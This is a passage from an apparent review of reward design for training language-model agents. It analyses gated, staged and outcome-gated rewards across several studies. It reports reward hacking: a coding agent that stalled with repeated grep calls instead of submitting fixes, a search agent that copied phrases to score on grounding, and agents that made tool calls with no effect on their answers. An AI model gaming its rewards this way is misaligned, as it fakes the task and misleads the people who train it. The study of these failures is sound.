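The gated reward scores higher in every comparison, but the gap of almost seven points on API-Bank probably overstates the gate's effect. The curriculum uses the same rewards to estimate difficulty, so changing the reward also changes which examples the model trains on. When the model trains on all the examples, the gated reward scores 2.4 points higher than the additive reward on API-Bank and 1.9 points higher on BFCL. Even these differences may not be due to the gate alone, since the additive reward comes from a different method and may differ in other ways.

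Much of the larger gap also comes from the third of API-Bank's three levels, where accuracy was 62.6% with the gated reward and 47.3% with the additive one. Accuracy on that level seems very sensitive to the details of training. It fell to 45.8% when Liu and colleagues kept the gate and changed only the curriculum's initial difficulty estimates.

Other tests are more reassuring. Across seven ways of dividing the weight between tool name, keys and values, overall accuracy on API-Bank stayed between 69.3% and 72.5%, so even the worst division beat the additive reward. The later steps mattered more. Rewarding only the tool name gave 64.2%, and adding the keys raised this to 69.5%.

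Even with the chain, the MATCH reward doesn't penalize extra calls, because the program finds the best match to each reference call and ignores the rest. An agent could call the weather tool several times with different cities, or try every tool on the list, and still get the full score as long as one call was right. A penalty for unmatched calls would fix this.

A chain suits steps that have a fixed order. StructRL, a method for training robots, instead uses a graph of prerequisites. Each subtask earns a reward only once, and only after the subtasks it depends on are complete. For example, a robot must open a drawer and pick up a cup before it can put the cup in the drawer, but it can do the first two in either order. A graph can express this directly, while a reward machine would need a separate state for each combination of completed subtasks.

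Because each subtask is rewarded only once, the robot can't collect more reward by repeatedly opening and closing the drawer, as the boat did by hitting the same targets.

### A gate on the quality of the reasoning

Shu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *SAIL-RL*, go furthest in making the reward depend on how a model reached its answer. They train models to answer questions about images. A model first decides whether the question needs step-by-step reasoning, then reasons if necessary, and then answers. The reward is

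R = 0.9 × (J × T × A) + 0.1 × F

*J* is 1 if the decision about reasoning matches a label for the question's difficulty, *A* scores the answer and *F* scores the format. *T* scores the reasoning, with another language model as the judge. It is the average of three yes-or-no checks:

- whether the logic is sound;
- whether the claims agree with the image, the question and general knowledge;
- whether the answer follows from the reasoning.

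If a model skips the reasoning on a hard question and guesses correctly, *J* is 0 and the model receives at most the 0.1 for format. The structure gate treats a lucky guess made without searching the same way.

The product can still give a reward when the reasoning fails a check, although Shu and colleagues describe it as a logical AND that gives one only when the decision, the reasoning and the answer are all correct. Because *T* is an average of three checks, reasoning that fails one of them still scores two thirds, and a correct answer then earns 0.7 in total. An answer unrelated to the reasoning before it could therefore keep most of its reward if the reasoning itself was sound and factual. Multiplying the three checks instead of averaging them would make each one a requirement.

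Even so, multiplying *J*, *T* and *A* worked better than averaging them. On MathVision, a set of maths problems with images, the product gave 49.4% accuracy and the average gave 46.1%. On LogicVista, which tests logical reasoning, the figures were 63.8% and 60.7%, and on MMMU, which covers many academic subjects, they were 66.1% and 63.8%.

A model trained on the answer reward alone scored 47.3% on MathVision and 61.4% on LogicVista, slightly better than the model trained on the averaged reward. Rewarding good decisions and good reasoning separately seems to have been slightly worse than not rewarding them at all, while making the answer reward depend on them helped. Supporters of the gate would expect this, because under an averaged reward a model can make up for poor reasoning with a correct answer. However, the differences are only a few points and come from a single model.

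A gate like this depends on its judge. Shu and colleagues found that yes-or-no verdicts worked better than scores from 0 to 1, by 2 to 4 points on the three benchmarks. They suggest that a language model cannot reliably tell reasoning worth 0.7 from reasoning worth 0.8, and that the resulting noise makes training less stable. The choice of judge mattered less, since replacing Gemini 2.5 Pro with a much smaller open model lowered accuracy by about one point.

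### Do these gates check more than form?

The table shows that one objection holds for some structure gates but not others: a program can check only the form of the required steps, so the agent will learn to produce the form.

| Source | Condition for the reward | What checks it | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Text has the required markers | Program | Accuracy and stability |
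| Tan and colleagues | Files exist and have valid formats | Program | Training reward and randomness |
| Liu and colleagues (MATCH) | Tool name, then keys, then values are correct | Program with a reference call | Accuracy |
| Shu and colleagues | Right decision about reasoning, and sound reasoning | Difficulty labels and a judge model | Accuracy, use of reasoning, consistency |
| Xiaomi | No confirmed cheating | Grading agent | Benchmark scores and confirmed cheating |

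The format gate and the file gate check only form. Whether this is a weakness depends on what the rest of the reward can detect. An agent could pass the file gate with an empty spreadsheet, but the judge would give it a low score, so the gate only has to catch fake files, which the judge misses. Checking only form is a bigger weakness when a gate checks that a rollout contains a search, because an exact-match answer reward also can't detect a search run only to pass the gate.

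The other three gates check content, and each needs something the designer may not have. MATCH needs the correct tool call in advance. SAIL-RL needs a difficulty label for every question and a judge to read the reasoning, and Xiaomi's gate needs a grader that can recognise cheating. An open-ended search task may have many good queries and no reference list to compare them with.

Wu and colleagues check the content of a search with less compute, although they use the check to reduce penalties rather than as a condition for the answer reward. For each question, they list the documents that the agent retrieved in its successful rollouts. If a search in a failed rollout returned some of the same documents, they reduce its penalty in proportion to the overlap. The overlap is a reasonable guide to search quality. A language model judged 83% of searches helpful when all their documents were on the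 list and 17% when none were.

This let an agent avoid penalties by repeating one good search, so Wu and colleagues added a gate. A search gets no relief from penalties if more than half of its reasoning repeats an earlier step, or if more than one of its documents has come up before. A designer could use the same overlap as a stricter condition for the answer reward, requiring a useful search rather than any search, although this would not rule out empty compliance.

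Most of these experiments measured accuracy, which is only indirect evidence about shortcuts. A more accurate agent may be taking fewer shortcuts, or it may just have learned more from a clearer reward. Liu and colleagues, for example, designed their gate to withhold credit for correct arguments sent to the wrong tool, but they don't report how often their trained agents still made that mistake. Xiaomi does log confirmed cheating, but only the cheating that the grader detects.

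Shu and colleagues provide the most direct measurements. Without a reward for the decision about whether to reason, their model reasoned on 90.4% of the problems in MathVision, a hard benchmark. With the reward, it reasoned on 99.8%. On OCRBench, which mainly tests reading text in images, the rate fell from 47.6% to 7.5%. The model had therefore learned when to reason, rather than to write out reasoning every time to pass a check.

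They also tracked whether the answers followed from the reasoning. Late in training, this consistency declined in the model trained only on correct answers, but stayed almost perfect in the model with the reasoning reward. The second result is partly to be expected, because that model was rewarded for consistency, and a model can learn to produce whatever its judge scores highly. The decline in the answer-only model doesn't have this problem, because its reward didn't measure consistency, and it is what the argument for gates predicts. But the experiment compared rewarding reasoning with not rewarding it, so it can't show whether multiplying the reasoning and answer scores preserves consistency better than adding them.

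## The case for adding reward terms in stages during training

An agent that has just started learning to search will produce few rollouts that both pass a structure gate and end in a correct answer. With a staged reward, the designer first rewards only the required step, then adds the answer reward once the agent performs that step reliably.

For the four rollouts on the Curious question, a stage that rewards only completed searches gives the two rollouts that searched (A and C) an advantage of +1 and the two that guessed (B and D) an advantage of −1. Training then reinforces the failed search as strongly as the successful one, which neither gate does. By the end of this stage, the agent should be searching in nearly every rollout. When training switches to the answer reward, most groups will contain good and bad searches but few lucky guesses, so training will rarely reinforce guessing.

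*R1-Searcher* (2025) trains a search agent in two stages. The model first learns to use an external retrieval system, then learns to search while it reasons so that it answers correctly. MATCH's curriculum instead changes the training examples and keeps the reward the same.

### Deciding when to change the reward

The simplest trigger for changing the reward is a fixed number of training steps. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (Dong, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 steps for each of its two stages. A fixed count is easy to run, but the reward changes on schedule whether the agent has yet to learn the first skill or learned it long ago.

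A designer can instead wait until measurements show that the agent is competent before changing the reward. Ma and colleagues do this by shifting reward weight from well-supported answers to correct ones as the agent's accuracy improves. The measurement has to be sound, because an agent that can pass the first-stage check by complying only superficially will reach the threshold without learning the skill.

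The weights can also depend on the position within a rollout. Ji, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, give a useful search more reward near the start of a rollout than near the end. A long rollout includes both the early and the late weights, so the agent learns to explore first and then search sparingly, but it doesn't learn one skill before another. Ji and colleagues therefore combine this weighting with two training stages, and start the second when the first has converged.

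### Learning the tools before the answers

Dong and colleagues train a model to answer questions about images using tools that zoom in, rotate or flip the image, and draw lines or points on it. When they rewarded tool use and correct answers together, the model often fell back on reasoning in text alone, so they separated the two rewards.

In the first stage, the questions test tool use. For example, the agent receives an upside-down page, and has to turn it and report which of the resulting images is the right way up. A program can check the answer using the page's known rotation. For the other tools, it uses the known location of an object in a photo or a point on a chart. Half of the tool reward depends on the best image the agent produced at any point, and half on the image it names in its answer. Rewarding only the best image led to many redundant tool calls, while rewarding only the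 named image discouraged exploration.

In the second stage, the agent earns reward for correct answers and nothing for using a tool. A format reward applies in both stages.

Dong and colleagues compared this with three ways of training the same 7-billion-parameter model in a single stage. The first used only the answer reward. The second added an outcome-gated bonus from DeepEyes, an earlier method, which the agent gets if its answer is right and it used at least one tool. The third added the first-stage tool rewards to the answer reward from the start. The table gives scores out of 100 on five of the eleven benchmarks.

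| Reward | Rotated documents | Shrunken infographics | High-resolution images | Small visual details | Tables |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.6 | 60.2 | 92.2 | 41.9 | 70.6 |
| Answer plus DeepEyes bonus | 71.1 | 62.5 | 84.3 | 44.1 | 68.3 |
| Answer and tool rewards together | 58.1 | 55.7 | 87.8 | 41.4 | 70.5 |
| Tool rewards, then answer | 77.3 | 71.0 | 91.2 | 46.5 | 70.2 |

The last two rows are the most informative because they compare the same rewards applied together and in sequence. Across all eleven benchmarks, applying them together was worse than using the answer reward alone on nine and better on one. Applying them in sequence was better than the answer reward alone on eight and worse by at most one point on the other three. When rewards are added seems to matter, as well as what they reward. However, each stage lasted 200 steps, so the staged model may have trained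 for twice as long as the others.

The DeepEyes bonus helped on some benchmarks and hurt on others. Dong and colleagues noticed that the agent often answered before it used the tools, so the tools could not have contributed to the answer. The agent still received the full bonus for this empty compliance.

### What keeps the first habit alive

After the switch, nothing directly rewards searching, so the habit lasts only if it helps the agent answer correctly. The untrained agent from the earlier example is right 40% of the time when it guesses and 30% when it searches. If the first stage gets it to search in 95% of rollouts without improving its queries, a group of sixteen rollouts still has a 56% chance of including at least one guess. Since guesses succeed more often than searches, the answer reward would gradually undo the first stage.

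If the first stage also taught the agent to search well enough to get 50% of answers right, the answer reward would favour searching. A good first stage therefore has to make searching useful as well as frequent, whereas a reward for any completed search only makes it frequent.

Dong and colleagues' tool rewards depend on using the tools accurately, and their agent kept using tools in the second stage. It made around three to five calls per question, while the agent trained only on answers stayed near one. The researchers used no penalty on drift from a reference model, which could in principle have preserved the habit, so the agent probably kept using the tools because they helped. The largest gains over the answer reward alone came on rotated documents, where turning the page makes it easier to read, and on shrunken infographics.

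*AgentGL* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests more cleanly whether the starting point matters. Its agent explores networks of linked texts, for example to identify a scientific paper's subject from its text and from related papers. It has four search tools and can make up to four searches. In the first stage, the agent earns rewards for format and correct answers, plus a bonus for each different tool it uses. In the second stage, a reward for reasoning at greater length about what it finds replaces the bonus, and after each search the agent is reminded to consider whether it needs another.

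The table averages the results over seven datasets.

| Training | Accuracy | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 65.9% | 3.99 |
| Second stage only | 62.7% | 0.02 |
| Both stages | 68.4% | 3.29 |

The agent kept searching after the bonus ended if it had gone through the first stage, but almost completely stopped if it hadn't, even though searching would have made it more accurate. The second-stage reward was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the earlier training, as the curriculum argument predicts. But the first stage also rewarded correct answers, so the result is better evidence for a temporary search bonus than for withholding the answer reward.

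An agent can quickly stop taking a step that doesn't help it earn the later reward. In a small open test on grade-school maths problems, a Qwen model with half a billion parameters initially put 39% of its answers between the requested markers. That share fell to 6% over 100 training steps with a reward that accepted the correct number even outside the markers. In another run, the number counted only if it was between the markers (a structure gate), and the share rose from 42% to 89%.

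The model had not gone through a first stage in either run, so the test doesn't show how quickly a trained habit fades. It does suggest that a designer who wants a step for its own sake, such as giving citations that a reader can check, should keep rewarding or requiring it after the first stage. The designer can combine staging with a gate, so that the agent first learns the step and the gate then keeps the agent doing it.

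### When the first stage teaches too much

In the same small test, rewarding the model only for the prerequisite, correct format, raised the share of responses in that format from 0.438 to 1.000, but accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025. Most of the drop in accuracy came in the first 20 training steps, by which time 97% of responses had the right format and only 6% had the right answer. Nearly every response then earned the same reward, so further training could change little.

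A competence trigger based on format would have ended this stage at about step 20, when accuracy had already fallen. The designer would also have to monitor accuracy and end the stage when it began to drop. Adding the answer reward in a second stage might have restored the lost accuracy, but the test had only one stage. It was also a single run with a very small model and 100 training problems, and larger models may lose accuracy less easily.

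Staging wasn't necessary here. When the reward weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3, accuracy rose from 26% to 33% and correct formatting rose from 39% to 84%. Dong and colleagues found the opposite when they combined their rewards. The likely reason is that a model can easily learn to write two markers while it learns maths, but using several visual tools accurately is harder to learn. A separate stage makes more sense for a step that is hard to learn.

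An agent can also carry too much of its first-stage behavior into the second stage. After its first stage, the AgentGL agent used nearly its full budget of four searches on every dataset. Ending the bonus did not fix this. Sun and colleagues got a lasting reduction only by combining a reminder to consider whether another search was needed with a reward for longer reasoning. Without the reminder, the agent searched as much as before. Without the reward, it searched less for a while and then returned to its earlier level. They also warn that stable results in the second stage depend on dividing the training data carefully between the stages.

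The agent kept searching after the bonus ended, as the designers wanted, but it also kept making unnecessary searches.

The model can also learn shortcuts in the first stage. When Dong and colleagues included already upright pages in the tool practice, the model learned to report that the original image was correct without turning anything. A reward for the right image cannot distinguish an agent that checked the page from one that assumed it was upright, so they changed the practice questions instead. Removing the upright pages raised the score on rotated documents from 67.1 to 79.4 and reduced the average number of tool calls from 7.0 to 4.3.

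### Changing the weights within a rollout

Ji and colleagues use seven reward terms to train an agent that answers questions by combining several documents. At each step, it can search, go back, answer, or refuse to answer because it lacks evidence. They call the first stage of training "discovery" and the second "refinement". In each stage, the reward terms' weights change steadily over a rollout of up to 20 steps.

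| What the agent does | Discovery, start to end of rollout | Refinement, start to end of rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a needed document | 2.0 to 1.0 | 1.0 to 0.5 |
| Repeats a query (penalty) | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.2 |
| Takes another step (penalty) | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.05 to 0.10 |
| Answers correctly | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.10 to 1.00 |

A designer has to check sums like these carefully, because the agent earns the search bonus whenever a search returns a needed document, even one it has already found. At step 5 in the discovery stage, repeating a successful query word for word would earn 1.75 for the document and lose about 0.23 for the repetition and the extra step. The net gain would be about 1.5, while a correct answer earns at most 0.1. The same incentive kept the boat in its lagoon. From step 6, another penalty on repeated searches removes most of the gain.

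A subtler problem is that the refinement stage only narrowly discourages an agent from delaying an answer it already knows. The reward for a correct answer rises by 0.045 with each step, while the penalty for another step is at least 0.05, so waiting a step may reduce the total reward by as little as 0.005.

Ji and colleagues compared these changing weights with a version that had the same two stages but constant weights within each. They tested both on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several documents, using three 8-billion-parameter models. Changing the weights raised accuracy by 1.8 points with a DeepSeek model and 1.7 with a Qwen model, but lowered it by 1.8 with a Llama model. Both versions beat a baseline without the step rewards by 2.4 to 4.5 points.

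The Llama scores in the comparison may have their labels swapped. In the paper's main results, the full method with changing weights scores 57.4% with Llama, the same score that the comparison lists for constant weights. If so, changing the weights helped all three models. Even then, the comparison doesn't include the same seven terms with constant weights and no stages, so it can't show how much the staging itself contributed. Ji and colleagues also train on preferences between pairs of actions, so their results may not carry over to GRPO.

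In one example, the agents had to name the US state that contains the launch site of the Mars Pathfinder spacecraft. The agent trained with constant weights kept rephrasing its query and took six steps to answer "Florida", while the agent trained with changing weights took two. On a question labeled unanswerable in the dataset, the first agent gave an answer after 13 steps, and the second refused to answer after four.

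### Tightening a gate gradually

A designer can also start with the answer reward and introduce the gate little by little. Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, study tasks in which a correct result counts only if its cost stays within a budget:

R = correct × (cost ≤ budget)

The budget might limit the number of tokens in a response or the number of dangerous squares a robot crosses. During training, the method sets the tightest budget at which the current agent still succeeds in half of its attempts, but never one tighter than the final target. If the agent can't succeed half the time even with no limit, the method sets the tightest budget that doesn't lower its success rate. As the agent improves, the budget moves towards the target. The method calculates the budget from rollouts the agent has already produced, so it needs no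 extra attempts.

They use a simple tree to explain why this can help. The agent starts at the top and turns left or right at each of *H* levels. Every path ends at a goal, but costs increase from left to right, and only the leftmost path meets the target budget. An agent that chooses at random finds this path with probability 1/2^H. If the full constraint applies from the start, the agent therefore needs 2^H attempts on average to earn its first reward.

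With the gradual method, the first budget accepts the left half of the paths. Half of the random attempts succeed, and all of those begin with a left turn, so the agent learns to turn left at the top. The next budget accepts roughly the left half of the remaining paths, which teaches the second turn, and so on down the tree. Learning each turn takes a number of attempts that grows roughly with *H*², and there are *H* turns, so the total grows with *H*³ instead of 2^*H*. For a tree with 20 levels, the theorem's formula gives about 12,000 attempts for 95% confidence, compared with about a million to find the correct path once by chance.

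The proof depends on every relaxed version of the tree task rewarding the correct first turns. A gate on searching may not meet this condition. If the relaxed version also accepts answers given without a search, it rewards guessing, which is not the first step of a good search. A gate would match the tree more closely if it first required any search, then a search that finds a relevant document, and finally an answer that depends on that document.

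Tzannetos and colleagues also tested the method on language models, using a strict limit on response length. On SVAMP, a set of simple maths word problems, they trained a Qwen maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. The figures below come from running the trained models on an Apple laptop chip.

| Training | Overall accuracy | Average tokens | Correct and within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 138 | 0% |
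| No limit | 91% | 121 | 0% |
| Full limit from the start | 61% | 5 | 61% |
| Gradually tighter limit | 74% | 3 | 74% |

Imposing the limit from the start gave the model little or no reward early in training, and tightening it gradually did 13 points better. Tzannetos and colleagues also tried tightening the limit at a fixed rate. This worked well for simpler agents when every task had the same limit, but gave inconsistent results when the limits differed between tasks. These findings favour tightening the limit according to measured competence rather than on a fixed schedule, at least where tasks vary in difficulty.

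The gate in these experiments leads the model to drop steps instead of requiring them. Near the end of training on a similar set of problems, one model's entire working for a question about a 30% discount was "100*.7=70". The results are good evidence that a model can learn to satisfy a strict gate more easily if the gate tightens gradually. They don't show that the same schedule would preserve a step the model would otherwise skip.

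### Counting shortcuts by hand

In *Offline-Online Curriculum RL for Multimodal Reasoning*, Deng, Du and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence on shortcuts by asking people to look for them. The researchers train a model to answer questions about images, moving from easier to harder questions and concentrating on the few reasoning steps that matter most.

They find these steps by showing the model progressively longer parts of a worked solution and measuring how much each added step changes its chance of answering correctly. They then give the model the solution up to just before a decisive step and reward it for completing the rest. They repeat the search during training because different steps become difficult as the model improves.

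Ten experts reviewed 500 sampled cases from each of four benchmarks. They counted a response as a shortcut if a strict majority agreed that the answer was right but the reasoning contained clear errors, contradictions or shortcuts. In one example from another model, which involved two people trading food, the model chose the right trade even though its reasoning had not settled whether one of them had any tomatoes.

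Deng and colleagues' model took fewer shortcuts than Vision-R1 and R1-OneVision on every benchmark. The average differences were 4.7 percentage points on MathVista, 3.3 on ChartQA, 3.0 on MME and 2.5 on ScienceQA.

These differences are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A drop of 4.7 points could mean a fall from 40% to 35.3%, which would leave most of the problem in place, or from 6% to 1.3%, which would nearly eliminate it. The samples are also fairly small. If about a fifth of responses were shortcuts, two samples of 500 could easily differ by 2.5 points by chance. It is reassuring, though, that all four differences are in the same direction.

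The larger difficulty is telling what caused the improvement. The other two models were trained differently, and Deng and colleagues' curriculum changes the questions and the decisive steps but not the weights on the reward terms. The study therefore supports rewarding important reasoning steps more than it supports introducing rewards in stages. A comparison within their own method comes closer to testing the schedule. Accuracy on MathVista was 69.8% when they updated the decisive steps during training and 68.1% when they identified them only once. But this comparison didn't measure shortcuts, which the experts counted only in the finished models.

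## The case for paying for good process only when the answer is right

The agent in the CoastRunners lagoon never finished the race because it kept collecting points that were easier to earn, though it didn't skip any steps. Supporters of the outcome gate consider this the most common way for training to go wrong. Almost any rollout can earn a reward for a valid tool call, while few earn the answer reward, so an agent that can collect the two separately may drift towards the easier one. A staged reward addresses this by ending the process reward after a while. An outcome gate keeps the process reward throughout training but limits it to rollouts that succeed.

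### A coding agent that stopped submitting its work

Sun and colleagues provide the clearest demonstration. Their coding agent gets an outcome reward that ranges from −2 for submitting nothing to 10 for fixing the bug, with 0 for a failed repair. The agent, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, first learned to imitate about 3,000 rollouts by a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, and then trained with GRPO for 100 steps. In each rollout, it has up to 15 turns to run shell commands, edit files, search the web and submit its work. Submitting ends the rollout.

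Every turn can also earn process rewards: 0.1 for a valid format, 0.1 if the tool runs without an error, and 0.2 for using the shell, the editor or the submit tool (0.1 for web search). The outcome has the highest priority, followed by the format and then the two tool rewards. A turn with an invalid format therefore earns nothing for its tool call, and a rollout whose outcome is below the threshold earns nothing for any of its turns.

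If these rewards simply add up over a rollout, an agent can earn more by stalling than by trying and failing:

| What the agent does | Additive | Gated |
|---|---|---|
| Runs 15 shell commands and never submits | 4.0 | −2.0 |
| Makes 15 calls, the last of which submits no changes | 5.0 | −1.0 |
| Makes 5 calls and submits a repair that fails | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Makes 15 calls and submits a repair that fails | 6.0 | 6.0 |
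| Makes 5 calls and fixes the bug | 12.0 | 12.0 |

Under the additive reward, just five tool calls earn enough to offset the penalty for never submitting. The gate makes never submitting the worst option, but it doesn't stop the agent from padding a rollout with pointless calls before it submits.

Sun and colleagues tested the agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source projects. The table gives the percentage of rollouts that reached each point.

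| Training | Submitted | Submitted changes | Fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47.6 | 19.6 | 0.2 |
| Additive, 25 steps | 19.4 | 6.6 | 0.0 |
| Additive, 100 steps | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Gated, 25 steps | 67.0 | 23.8 | 0.2 |
| Gated, 75 steps | 93.8 | 22.4 | 0.2 |
| Gated, 100 steps | 80.6 | 17.2 | 0.2 |

With the additive reward, the total reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell. The agent had learned to run "grep", a command that searches files for text, until it ran out of turns. In one rollout it spent its first nine turns searching and viewing files, although the bug report already gave the location of the faulty code.

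The gate prevented this collapse, but the agent still fixed only one bug in 500, the same as before. At step 75, 71.4% of all rollouts submitted no changes, which earns −1 instead of −2, so the agent had mostly learned to end the rollout. By step 100 it was changing the code less often than before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 fixed 16.4% of the bugs with the same tools, so the task was possible but probably too hard for such a small model.

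A second test, on 50 Linux kernel crashes, looks somewhat better. The share of rollouts that submitted changes rose from 12% to 42% by step 75, although none of the changes fixed a crash.

### Where to set the threshold

Sun and colleagues also trained the agent with four different thresholds:

| Threshold | When the agent gets process rewards |
|---|---|
| −2 | Always |
| −1 | If it submits |
| 0 | If it submits changes |
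| 10 | If it fixes the bug |

With a threshold of −2, the share of rollouts that submitted and the share that submitted changes both fell to zero after 75 steps. With a threshold of 10, both rates improved, but more slowly than at −1. An agent that fixes almost nothing almost never clears a threshold of 10, so this setting nearly removes process rewards. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from withholding process rewards when the agent achieves nothing. The remaining process rewards may help it learn faster.

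The experiment also resolves the disagreement between the paper's formula and its description of the method. If the gate closed at exactly the threshold, as in the formula, a gate with a threshold of 10 could never open. The main runs, with a threshold of 0, therefore almost certainly required only a non-empty set of changes. This is an outcome gate with a very low standard, because it rewards good process when the agent has handed in some work, whether or not the work is right.

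### A search agent with five rewards

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (the book with the subtitle *What Broke & Why*), describes a similar failure in a search agent with 4 billion parameters. Its reward had five terms:

R = F1 + grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid actions

F1 is the word-overlap score. Each term after it has a weight, which is omitted here. The grounding term rewards an answer whose words appear in the retrieved passages. The other three terms penalise tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls.

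After 500 training steps, the agent answered an average of 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right across several datasets. After 1,000 steps, that average had fallen to 19.9%, although the agent's training reward was about 0.50 and its grounding score had reached about 88%. Around step 1,302, its responses grew long enough to hit the length limit, and training collapsed. Verma doubled the limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416, which suggests that the limit had not caused the first collapse.

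The agent's reward rose while its answers got worse. Verma's explanation is that the agent learned to look busy by searching a lot and producing answers that seemed well supported. But at step 1,000 it was making only about one query per question, which better fits a strategy of searching once and copying a phrase from the results. That strategy avoids the penalties for cost and redundancy and still scores well on grounding.

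The size of the drop from 26.8% to 19.9% is uncertain. Verma reports two later evaluations of a single model, each with 500 questions per dataset, that gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%, and hasn't yet reconciled them. The gap between those averages is larger than the drop, so a small change in how Verma ran the tests could account for much of the drop.

Verma's remedy was to multiply the four other terms by a gate:

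R = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (grounding − cost − redundancy − invalid actions)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0.5 when F1 is 0 to 0.73 when F1 is 1. The terms in brackets add nothing if the answer is completely wrong and 73% of their value if it is completely right.

To find out which parts of this design mattered, Verma changed one at a time:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| F1 only | Collapsed, with excessive tool calls |
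| No gate, all five terms added up | Survived, but did worse and declined |
| Gate kept, Clip-Cov removed | Survived, but progress was erratic |
| Constant gate | Worst of the four, according to Verma |

Clip-Cov is a method for keeping the agent's choices varied during training. Verma concludes that the gate improves the quality of training but is not what prevents a run from collapsing. This weakens Verma's explanation of the earlier collapse, which blamed reward terms that are granted independently. In the later test, a run with the same reward structure did not collapse, probably because it also used Clip-Cov. The last result is hard to interpret, since a gate that ignores correctness is just another weighted sum, and it is odd that it did worse than a run that collapsed.

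Verma also reports trying to remove individual terms. The run without grounding ran out of memory around step 618, Verma paused the run without the cost penalty around step 250, and the run without the redundancy penalty never started. The evidence for the gate is therefore better than the evidence for the particular terms behind it.

The gated agent averaged 28.2% on six datasets, against 33.9% for the 3-billion-parameter version of Search-R1, which Jin and colleagues trained with exact match as the only reward. The gated agent was slightly ahead on TriviaQA and HotpotQA but 25 points behind on PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because Search-R1 trained on batches about eight times as large and Verma adjusted only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

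### Penalties behind a closed gate

A wrong answer closes Verma's gate, which cancels penalties as well as rewards, and three of the four terms behind the gate are penalties. Suppose a rollout's repeated searches carry a penalty of 0.4. The agent receives about 0.71 instead of 1 if its answer is right, but if its answer is wrong it receives 0 however many searches it wasted.

When every rollout gets a question wrong, the gate removes the behavioural reward terms, so training does nothing to discourage repeated queries or malformed calls. Agents are most likely to behave this way on such hard questions. Verma found that agents trained without the behavioural terms sent far more queries than they needed.

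Moving all the penalties outside the gate would teach the agent to give up quickly on hard questions, because when every answer in a group is wrong, the rollout with the fewest searches would score highest. It might be better to gate only the penalty for searching, since a failed search may have been worth trying, and to penalize malformed calls in every rollout, since such calls never help.

If the penalties on a correct rollout add up to more than about 1.37, the reward falls below 0 and a completely wrong answer scores higher. A designer can prevent this by capping the total penalty at 1.

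### Combining a gate with weights

NVIDIA's *GDPO* tests the outcome gate on a different kind of easy reward, one for staying within a length limit. Liu and colleagues trained maths models to answer correctly within 4,000 tokens. The models often learned to keep their responses short within about 100 training steps, but became less accurate as they did so.

Liu and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the way GRPO handles a sum of rewards. Suppose two rollouts can each earn a reward of 1 for being correct and another for being short. If one earns nothing and the other earns one reward, their advantages are −1 and +1. The advantages are the same if the better rollout earns both rewards, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. Training therefore reinforces a response that is short and correct no more strongly than one that is only short.

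The GDPO method calculates a separate advantage for each reward and then adds them together. A rollout that earns both rewards now gets +2, and one that earns a single reward gets +1. Finally, GDPO rescales the totals across the whole training batch so they don't grow as the designer adds rewards.

Computing advantages separately for each reward doesn't solve every problem with summing rewards. In an example Liu and colleagues give to support their claim that separate advantages also help when totals are equal, two rollouts earn only one of two rewards and a third earns only the other. All three total 1, so GRPO gives no learning signal. GDPO gives none either, because the two sets of advantages are exact opposites and cancel. If the rewards in this example are for correctness and length, neither method can favor a correct answer that is too long over a wrong answer that is short.

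A gate can. Liu and colleagues write it as a general rule, in which an easy reward *e* counts only if a harder reward *h* reaches a threshold *t*:

counted reward = e if h ≥ t, otherwise 0

With the length reward gated on correctness, a long correct answer earns 1 and a short wrong one earns 0.

The table gives average accuracy over five sets of maths problems and, in brackets, the average share of responses over the length limit. Before this training, the model scored 68.0% and exceeded the limit in 54.2% of its responses.

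| Length reward | Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| For every short response | 1 | 68.3% (0.9%) | 68.8% (0.2%) |
| For every short response | 0.25 | 68.8% (2.1%) | 69.3% (1.6%) |
| Only if correct | 1 | 68.3% (10.7%) | 70.4% (4.9%) |
| Only if correct | 0.25 | 70.6% (20.2%) | 71.2% (13.8%) |

Liu and colleagues' conclusion that ordinary GRPO can't turn the looser length limit into better answers holds at a weight of 1, where average accuracy doesn't change. At a weight of 0.25, however, GRPO with the gate reaches 70.6%, slightly more than GDPO with the gate at full weight. Combining the gate with the lower weight helped GRPO more than either did alone, which suggests that designers can use both.

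The gate also makes the weight easier to use. With gated GRPO, the share of overlong responses to AIME problems rose steadily from 29.2% to 51.2% as the weight fell from 1 to 0.25. Without the gate, the share stayed between 2.1% and 2.5% until the weight reached 0.25. With GDPO, it jumped from 12.3% to 31.9% at the first reduction in weight and then barely moved.

Despite these gains, the model broke the length limit more often because wrong answers no longer earned a reward for being short. Training therefore stopped encouraging brevity on problems the model couldn't solve. Verma's agent has the same side effect, since wasted searches aren't penalized when the answer is wrong. A designer who needs a limit to hold on every response, perhaps because long responses are expensive, shouldn't enforce that limit only when the answer is right.

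Verma also tried four variants that gave each reward its own advantage, and none beat the single gated reward. Verma's explanation is that grounding, cost and correctness tend to rise and fall together in a search agent, so separate advantages conflict. But these results are weak evidence against separate advantages, because one variant crashed, another ran out of memory around step 213 and a third reached only about step 250, while the gated agent trained for 750 steps.

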